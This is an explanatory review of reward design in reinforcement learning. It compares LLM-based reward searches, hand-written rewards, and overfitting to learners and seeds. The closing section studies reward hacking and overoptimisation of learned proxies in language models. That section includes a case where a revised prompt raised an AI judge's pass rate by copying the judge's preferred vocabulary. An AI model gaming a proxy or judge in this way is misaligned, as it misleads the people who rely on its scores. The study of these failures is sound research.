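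The averages can also mislead. Liu and colleagues report that MLREF's average score on seven tasks was 25.2% higher than the best competitor's. On their scale, 0 is the result of training on the metric itself and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. In Franka Cabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet, those two results were only 0.04 and 0.11. Dividing by such a small gap turns MLREF's near-perfect 0.997 into 13.7 and RF-Agent's 0.701 into 9.4, while almost every other score lies between 0.8 and 2.5. Without this task, Eureka has the highest average at 1.64, followed by MLREF at 1.56 and RF-Agent at 1.49. On ten further tasks that require two hands, Eureka's average success rate was 66.4% and RF-Agent's was 65.1%, although Gao and colleagues had found RF-Agent clearly better on tasks of this kind.

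### A comparison with equal training budgets

The benchmark BIRD, which researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic released in October 2026, removes many of these differences. It describes each method as a list of settings for one shared program. The settings cover what the language model sees, how many candidates it writes, what ranks them and so on, and methods that make the same choice run the same code. The researchers implemented 14 published methods and compared six:

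- Eureka.
- RF-Agent.
- REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and breeds new ones from the best.
- R\*, which moves terms from one reward to another and refits their numerical settings.
- CARD, which writes one reward per round and can reject it before training.
- RDA, from *RDA* (2026), which ranks policies by the judgement of a vision-language model instead of the metric.

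The comparison covered 21 simulated tasks: ten for a robot arm (Meta-World), five in MuJoCo, four in which a robot assists a person (Assistax) and two for a humanoid robot (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which used about a tenth of the training. Within each group of tasks, every method used the same learning algorithm.

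REvolve did best overall and lost only to RDA, on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than expected given its small budget.

Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights and rarely changed a reward's structure. The search did not work by rediscovering the simulator's own reward. The researchers measured the distance between that reward and the best one from each round, using a metric that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the simulator's own did not produce better policies, which fits the theory of optimal rewards.

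### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching them on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end.
- Summarising the feedback for the language model.
- Ranking candidates by task success.
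- Showing the language model a history of four turns.

At the usual 95% level, about one in 40 useless choices would look helpful by chance, so one of the four could be a false positive. The choices with no clear benefit included tips on reward engineering, access to the simulator's source code, a population of 16 surviving rewards and REvolve's separate populations.

Feedback on individual reward terms also had no clear benefit, although removing it had lowered Eureka's performance by 28.6% in 2023. The tasks and language models differed, so both results may be correct. The benefit of repeated rounds was also uncertain. With 16 candidates in total, a single round did worst on three of ten Meta-World tasks, and on the others it made no clear difference how the candidates were divided into rounds. With 80 candidates, one round without any feedback did about as well on average as ten rounds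 of eight.

To see how far simple choices could go, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four of the harder Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, raised the success rate by 21 percentage points over RDA. It makes five additions:

- The language model explains its design before writing the code.
- The search uses the best checkpoint according to the candidate's own reward.
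- The judge gives a continuous score, twice.
- The judge sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as images.
- The current best reward stays in place until another beats it.

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs from ERA-U only in ranking by a numerical score instead of the judge's rating. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used during development, so their ranks were not simply the result of tuning to those tasks. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, the strongest published method. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain, because *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* names REvolve as an exception among the metric-based methods that ERA-U outranked.

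### What the benchmark leaves open

Because the methods share the same code, language model, learning algorithm and training budget, a difference in scores is much more likely to come from the search method. However, the researchers had to shrink some methods to fit the budget. Eureka had eight candidates per round instead of 16, RF-Agent had five rounds instead of 11, and REvolve had three populations instead of 13. A method that needs a long search could do better at its original size.

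They also used only one language model to write rewards, and the choice of model can matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept 41% of its performance on three tasks. It kept between 53% and 73% when they removed any one of its three main mechanisms.

For a designer with a known metric, the largest gap in the evidence is that the metric-based methods ranked policies by the actual metric only on Meta-World. There, they chose between rewards using the success rate that also determined their final scores. On the other 11 tasks, they used the return from the simulator's built-in reward. In several MuJoCo tasks, for example, the final score was the distance travelled, while the built-in reward favored speed and penalized effort. The comparison therefore does not show how well these methods would do on those 11 tasks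 if they ranked policies by the actual metric. All the tasks involve robot control, so the results may not carry over to problems such as trading or network management.

### Replacing the metric with a judge

RDA is for designers who can describe what they want but have no score for it. For example, a designer might ask a humanoid robot to walk to a package "with natural motion" and push it with both hands. A vision-language model divides the instruction into subtasks, and each candidate reward is a weighted sum of terms for those subtasks. After training, the vision-language model rates each subtask from images of the policy in action. RDA uses these ratings to choose the best reward and guide the next revision. The ratings can reflect that the robot pushed with one hand, which a success rate based on the package's position would miss.

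However, the judge in BIRD received only 20 images from a run of 500 or 1,000 steps. Such images may show whether an arm has pressed a button, but not how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's skin. The judge was also least accurate on the best policies, so its ranking becomes less reliable as the search finds better policies. Its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly double its error on weaker ones.

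ERA-S and ERA-U differ only in the ranking signal, so comparing them shows how much performance is lost when a judge replaces the score. ERA-S ranked higher, although ERA-U still beat most methods that had access to a score. However, ERA-U's development did rely on a metric, because the researchers used success rates to choose between its 24 trial configurations.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) uses language models to create a metric. Its method, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the system and the goal. One model proposes a way to measure success, and another turns it into code that scores recorded runs. LEARN-Opt does this three times and chooses the best reward by a vote among the three programs. Using more than three programs made little difference, and giving each program several metrics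 made the choices agree less often with those based on the human-defined metric.

They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that received the human-defined metric, which shows what the invented one loses. The table gives averages over ten searches, with standard deviations, when the final policy trained on the same random seed as in the search:

| Task and measure | Simulator's default reward | Invented metric | Given metric |
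|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 6.27 ± 2.40 | 8.12 ± 0.42 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.93 ± 0.67 | 5.33 ± 0.32 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.64 ± 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
| Franka Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.38 ± 0.37 |

Searches did better on average with the given metric on all four tasks, and their results were much more consistent on Ant and Quadcopter. The best of the ten searches was often about as good with an invented metric, which is the basis for Cardenoso and Caarls's claim that LEARN-Opt performs comparably to Eureka. But they used the human-defined metric to identify the best search, so a designer without such a metric would not know which of the ten results to keep.

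### The cost of a search

Training dominates the cost. A search with five rounds, ten candidates per round and a million steps per policy takes

5 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 50 million steps,

compared with one million for a designer who already has a good reward. BIRD's searches took 40 million steps on most tasks and 800 million on the assistive ones, where each policy trained for 20 million. On average, a Meta-World search occupied eight virtual processor cores for about five hours, and a HumanoidBench search took about 24 hours of computing on an H200 GPU. The language models used about 1.5 million tokens per search.

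Repeated searches multiply these figures. Eureka trained 400 policies per task over five searches, and Gao and colleagues allowed 512 candidates for each of their two-handed tasks. They acknowledge that their tree search does not reduce the number of training runs.

More candidates help, up to a point. In Chang and colleagues' tests on a pen-handling task, the success rate rose from 39% with one round of 16 candidates to 90% with five rounds and 92% with seven. Five rounds of four candidates, 20 in total, reached 60%, so feedback between rounds seems to have helped considerably more than the four extra candidates. A designer with many processors might still prefer fewer, larger rounds, because candidates in the same round can train at the same time.

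### Cheaper screening

The simplest way to reduce training is to reject bad rewards before training on them. BIRD runs each program for one step to check for errors. CARD also checks whether a new reward gives stored successful trajectories a higher total than failed ones. Such tests may reject few rewards when the language model is good. During the development of ERA-U, all of roughly 600 candidates passed a test of whether they gave an expert more reward than a random policy.

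Other methods make each training run more efficient. RDA starts new policies from the best one so far, although this had no clear benefit in BIRD's tests. In LaRes, agents with different reward functions share their experience, and the algorithm recalculates the rewards in that experience for each agent.

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, combine screening with short training runs to design rewards for a robot that moves through crowds. Their search keeps eight candidates and has three stages:

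1. For ten rounds, it compares each reward's ranking of recorded trajectories with a ranking by simple rules that put success first. This requires no training and takes minutes per round.
2. For 16 rounds, it trains a small policy briefly on each candidate, and the language model revises the rewards using the results.
3. For three rounds, it trains full policies for ten million steps each.

The third stage takes 24 full training runs, or 240 million steps. Full training in all 29 rounds would have taken 232 runs and 2.3 billion steps. The resulting robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 89.4% for a hand-written reward and 86.7% for Eureka. Most of the improvement came from the first two stages, which alone reached 92.9%. Full training reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but increased timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%.

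This approach depends on rankings from the low-compute stages predicting those from the high-compute stages. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that scores have similar distributions at each stage, but that does not establish that the same rewards rank highest. The first stage also favours rewards that imitate the metric. It could reject something like the thirst penalty in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, because recorded trajectories don't show how a reward affects learning.

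## Learned rewards compared with hand-engineered ones

A search that trains hundreds of policies is worth running only if it finds a better reward than an engineer would have written. Most engineers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy on it, look at the behaviour and revise. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

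Hand-engineered rewards can be poor even in published work. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a check of nine driving rewards from research papers. Seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. This mistake is easy to make. For example, if a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for crashing, it gets 3 for driving four stretches and then crashing, but 0 for staying parked.

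### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. More than half were PhD students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could for a small version of Hungry-Thirsty, with a bonus for the top ten. They chose the four numbers in the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings. The metric was the number of steps without hunger. Every available algorithm could learn from that metric directly, but 97% of participants added other incentives.

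To test the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated the optimal policy for each and compared its score with the best possible. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% of participants had written a reward under which even a perfect learner would fail at the task in some layouts.

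The main cause was judging each state on its own, which 83% of participants did. One participant considered it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, acceptable to be only hungry, worse to be only thirsty and worst to be both, and assigned rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1. The order is sensible, but the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine moves from the water. Even if the agent arrives before it gets thirsty, the walk earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, about ten meals earn 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The whole trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step, so the optimal policy is never to eat.

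Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this did not always help. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state.

### Overfitting a reward to its learner

A reward can also define the task correctly and still work with only one learner. Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a *learning context*. Let J(r, D) be the average metric score of policies trained on reward r in a set of contexts D. Reward r₁ *overfits* to a few contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

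J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁), but J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D),

where D is the wider range of contexts that matter. Suppose a delivery robot trained with PPO delivers 16 parcels under reward A and 15 under reward B. If the averages over several algorithms are 10 for A and 14 for B, then A overfits to PPO.

The researchers tested how common this is by training Q-learning agents on 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards, with ten agents per reward, and repeating the experiment with other settings. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, τ was 0.07, which means the two rankings agreed on only about 54% of pairs. Changing the learning rate gave a τ of 0.11. The researchers also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. τ was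 0.25 between PPO and A2C, both policy gradient methods, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C, but 30 new agents per algorithm averaged about 139,000 and 15,000, which roughly halved the gap. Other differences are well established. Across 1,000 agents per setting, a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise kept agents free of hunger for an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

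The researchers also looked for overfitting among the participants. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This test is looser than the formal definition of overfitting because it does not check that the submitted reward was better in the participant's own setup, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly rather than overfitted.

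### Automated search overfits too

Trying all 5,196 rewards is itself an automated search, and which reward performed best depended on the learner. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward gave 0.5 for not being hungry and −0.05 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0 for being only thirsty and −1 for being hungry. In 16 of 18 tests, the best reward for one setting significantly outperformed a reward from the top three for another.

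An optimal reward is designed to suit its learner, so its dependence on that learner is a fault only if the learner may change. Most reward searches don't include tests with other learners. For example, *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) defines the problem as finding the best reward for a fixed learning algorithm, and uses each benchmark's published configuration.

Searches can also overfit to the random seeds of their training runs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards for seeing new views and for picking up, dropping and toggling objects in small grid worlds. One search used CMA-ES, which samples new candidates around the most successful ones, and the other picked 120 candidates at random. Each candidate's score came from three training runs on each of two tasks. When Metoyer retested the top three from each search on ten new seeds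 per task, all three CMA-ES rewards scored lower, by 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The three from random search scored slightly higher than before and finished ahead of the CMA-ES rewards. The results show that a search's winning score can overstate how well a reward works, but each search was run only once, so they don't show which method is better.

Changing the learner during the search should help. Metoyer cites 2020 work by Zheng and colleagues in which rewards learned over many agents' lifetimes also worked for other kinds of agents.

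### A cheaper check on a reward

An engineer can catch some mistakes before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which applies Kendall's τ to a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

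Suppose a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this gamble form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states.

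Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient on Hungry-Thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and, under three conditions, chose between two rewards at a time. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on average across three learning algorithms and many settings.

| Information shown | Correct choices | Mental workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
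| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant. The timings exclude the work of ranking the trajectories. A designer whose metric scores single trajectories can use it to rank them without extra work, as the researchers did.

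The coefficient measures whether a reward defines the task, not how well the reward guides learning. A sparse metric used as its own reward would score a perfect 1, even if an agent learned from it slowly.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with weights from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% with weights from the five who did not. Both averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small. Setting the weights was still laborious, at 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without, so the researchers developed a method that fits the reward automatically by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient.

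### The approaches side by side

The table compares hand-written rewards with the three main ways of obtaining one from a metric.

| | Written by hand | Fitted to the metric's scores | Adjusted by gradient | Searched as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the metric | Varies greatly between engineers | Beat hand-written rewards in one network task and one driving task | Beat the task's own reward in 15 Atari games, with extra tuning | Matched or beat human-written rewards on 24 of 29 robot tasks |
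| Training needed | One run per revision | One run, plus tests of candidate policies | One run, with more computation per update | Tens to hundreds of runs |
| Readability | Good | Poor | Poor | Usually good |
| New learner | May need a new reward | Totals stay accurate, but guidance may suffer | May need retraining | May need a new search |
| Left to the designer | Terms, weights, learner's settings | Metric, network, method's settings | Metric, network, method's settings | Metric, task description, search budget |

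People can find errors in a hand-engineered reward by reading it. If an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the number of steps it takes, which anyone can check. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to diagnose the reward that kept an agent drinking forever. If a neural network had the same flaw, people could find it only by examining the network's outputs or the agent's behaviour.

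### Unequal tuning

The comparisons behind the scores in the table did not always treat both sides equally. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, show how much this can affect results. They used the same automatic search to tune the reward's weights, the learner's settings or both, with equal computing budgets. SAC is another widely used learning algorithm. The table gives median scores on each task's metric.

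| Task and learner | Neither tuned | Reward only | Learner only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO (distance) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO (distance) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC (distance) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table, SAC (dirt removed) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO (time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

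On Ant, tuning the learner raised the score by 20%, while tuning the reward did not improve it. A researcher who tuned both and compared the result with an untuned baseline could easily attribute the whole gain to the new reward. But on Humanoid with SAC, tuning the reward helped more than tuning the learner, and tuning both helped most.

The bias in published comparisons goes both ways. Extra tuning favoured the learned reward in LIRPG's Atari tests and the human rewards in Eureka's.

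*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares generated rewards with an unusually strong hand-written baseline, the reward that experts refined over a long period for GT Sophy, a superhuman agent for the video game Gran Turismo. A language model wrote the new rewards from a one-sentence instruction. In each of four rounds, a vision-language model picked the best agent and a person commented on its driving. The setup favoured the expert reward because the learner kept GT Sophy's settings and the evaluation disqualified any agent that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

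All ten searches produced an agent that met these limits, and three of the ten agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten agents met the limits. The search could therefore compete with years of expertise, but it relied on a person to say what was wrong with the driving.

### The cost of people and machines

Hand-engineering a reward takes a long time when training is slow. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) train simulated human arms to point, type and press buttons. Each change to the reward takes 12 to 72 hours to test, so twenty changes, one after another, would take between 10 and 60 days.

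Automated searches test more candidate rewards, but many contribute little. Li and colleagues examined a tree search on seven two-handed robot tasks. Of its 684 candidates, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor influenced a later one, though each required a training run. In their own method, a language-model agent can consult every earlier result before writing the next batch. With the same number of candidates, its average success rate on ten such tasks was 29.9% higher than the mean of the competing searches.

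Before the final run, each Gran Turismo search trained 20 agents for two days each instead of the usual ten, for a total of about 40 days of training. An engineer could use the same amount of training to test 20 hand-engineered rewards. The search saves the engineer's time but does not make training faster.

Fitting a reward during a single training run, as LR4GPM does, avoids this multiplication, apart from the runs needed to tune the method.

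### Whether learning removes reward engineering

LR4GPM, which Qian and colleagues present as a way to avoid reward engineering, removes the need to write a formula for the reward at each step. But someone has already chosen the weights in the metric, and the designer still has to choose the reward network and the method's settings.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) clearly divides the work between the designer and the algorithm. The designer writes pass-or-fail tests that define success and indicative tests that measure progress, both applied to whole trajectories. To compare two trajectories, the algorithm first counts the tests each one passes. If the counts are equal, it compares the trajectories on the hardest tests and then on the measures that most need improvement. It fits a return function to these comparisons and uses least squares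 to divide each trajectory's return among its steps.

In one task, a simulated walker has to run with its body upright and its torso high enough. The built-in reward is

((3 · stand + upright)/4) · ((5 · move + 1)/6),

where each word stands for a score for that aim. Although height has three times the weight of uprightness, an agent trained on this reward ran upright but too low. With tests instead of weights, the agent matched its speed and met the other two requirements, although its performance was less steady.

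The designer no longer had to choose the 3 or the 5, but did have to choose a threshold for each requirement. The researchers also built their tests from the same quantities as the hand-written reward, so an engineer had already chosen what to measure. Their method matched or beat the built-in rewards with SAC as the learner, but did much worse than them on some tasks with PPO. The method also has its own constant, and performance drops if it is too large or too small.

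Searches that use language models have similar hidden inputs. For Gran Turismo, the researchers had to give the variables clear names and comments before the model could write rewards with them. The model also chose the weights, but imperfectly. When the researchers adjusted only the weights in its other rewards, those rewards became almost perfectly correlated with the best one. Much of the difference between good and bad rewards was therefore in the weights, which engineers find hard to set by hand.

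### When to write the reward by hand

If the metric itself can serve as a reward, it is the first candidate to try. Among the 107 expert-written rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, the metric was the best for both PPO and A2C. If an agent learns well from it, hand-engineering a reward or searching for one is unnecessary.

Hand-engineering is also the better choice when people know which events matter. In Metoyer's experiment, the reward found by CMA-ES transferred to a new task, in which the agent had to find a key and open a locked door. Agents trained with it did better than those trained on the task reward alone, but solved the task with only 4 of 20 seeds. With a hand-designed reward that detected picking up the key and opening the door, they solved it with all 20. The reward found by search did better on a task where the hand-designed reward had no such events.

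A third case is a family of similar tasks that are slow to train, where one study can serve many designers. Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies to learn how three reward terms interact: closeness to the target, a bonus for completing the task and a penalty for effort. They found that closeness guides the movement and the bonus ensures that the agent finishes, while the effort penalty is optional and mainly smooths the motion. The guidelines they drew from these results also worked for typing and using a joystick. A designer who follows them can start with a readable reward and needs far fewer trials.

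Finally, a designer may have no usable metric. Ma and colleagues point out that a metric for good racing is not necessarily easier to write than a reward. When it isn't easier, optimising a hastily written metric only moves the design problem from the reward to the metric.

For a hand-written reward, Knox recommends starting with the fewest outcomes that separate success from failure, combining them in a weighted sum and keeping any shaping in a separate function. An automatic search can then tune the weights together with the learner's settings, as Dierkes and colleagues did. Their searches used the equivalent of 80 to 133 full training runs, so this is practical only where training is fairly quick. Testing the selected reward on new seeds and with a second learning algorithm would catch much of the overfitting that occurs in both manual and automatic tuning.

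## When the learned reward departs from the metric

An algorithm that learns a reward r̂ from a metric J can compare the two only on the trajectories collected so far. Training the policy on r̂ produces new trajectories, on which r̂ and J may disagree. The learned reward is therefore only a proxy for the metric, and increasing r̂ may increase J for a while and then decrease it.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

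*Reward hacking* means that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′), but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes performance worse. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. A proxy that counts only the attic, however, ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much.

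Even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0, although the kitchen is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable. That doesn't mean training will lead to hacking, because the definition only requires that a misleading pair of policies exists, and training may never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when a policy earns less true reward than that base policy.

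*Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy until the true score stops improving or falls. To detect it in practice, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests checking whether the proxy rises from one step to the next while an independent measure of performance falls. This check misses cases where performance stays flat. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised a language model's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

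### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a task has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Metric | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The errors nearly cancel, averaging −0.05. But a policy that fully optimises the learned reward always produces C, the worst outcome. Optimisation favours outcomes with a high r̂, and r̂ can be high because the outcome is good or because the error is positive.

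The metric may improve before it declines. Suppose the initial policy produces A in 45% of runs, B in 50% and C in 5%. Since C is rare, the algorithm had few examples from which to learn its value. A simple way to optimise r̂ is *best-of-n*, which makes n runs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The average metric score of the chosen run is

0.4 + 0.5 · 0.95ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.5ⁿ.

| n | Average learned reward | Average metric score | Share of C |
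|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 92% |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, which raises both the learned reward and the metric. Once B has almost disappeared, the learned reward can rise further only if C replaces A. The learned reward never falls, so watching it alone would not show that the metric peaked at n = 3.

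Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n because it can make the policy produce trajectories unlike any in the data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. It may learn to reward length even when extra words no longer help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as a shift of this kind, in which the reward model is trained on the initial policy's outputs but must score those of an increasingly different policy. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), most of the damage comes from errors among the highest-scoring outputs.

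### Errors that do little harm

If the learned reward is 0.2 too low for every outcome, the outcomes keep the same order and the optimiser makes the same choice. Wahi points out that best-of-n cannot cause a systematic decline when the proxy is the true reward plus a constant. In reinforcement learning, however, the error is harmless only if its total is the same for every trajectory. A reward that is 0.01 too high at every step adds 1 to a run of 100 steps and 5 to a run of 500 steps, so an agent can gain reward by delaying the end of a run when it is able to.

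Random errors are also fairly harmless if they are new each time. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) show in *On Training in Imagination* that zero-mean noise leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average and only makes it more variable. But a trained network makes the same error whenever the same trajectory occurs, and the policy can learn to repeat that trajectory.

Even repeatable errors do not always cause a decline. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true value X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. The true value then rises, on average, by a fixed share of any gain in the proxy:

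Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real and the true value never falls. A decline therefore requires a different pattern of errors, such as errors that grow as outputs become less like the training data.

### The 2022 experiments

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation but seldom measured it, because human judgements were expensive. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which could score any answer and so served much like a known metric. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

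The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, they measured the distance d between the optimised policy and the initial one. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The gain in gold score was approximately

- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

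The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Penalising this distance, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. This result may depend on the training settings.

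### When performance falls and when it does not

More recent theory explains why some proxies cause a decline and others do not. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that as n increases in best-of-n sampling, the average true score has at most one turning point, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

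*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) identifies when accuracy rises and then falls. Suppose the proxy's scores for correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Accuracy follows this pattern if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

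n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n\* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n\* is about 3,000.

The amount of data also limits how much optimisation a proxy can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

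√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks a decline without offering a larger gain. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence that the gain grows slowly than that it follows this exact formula.

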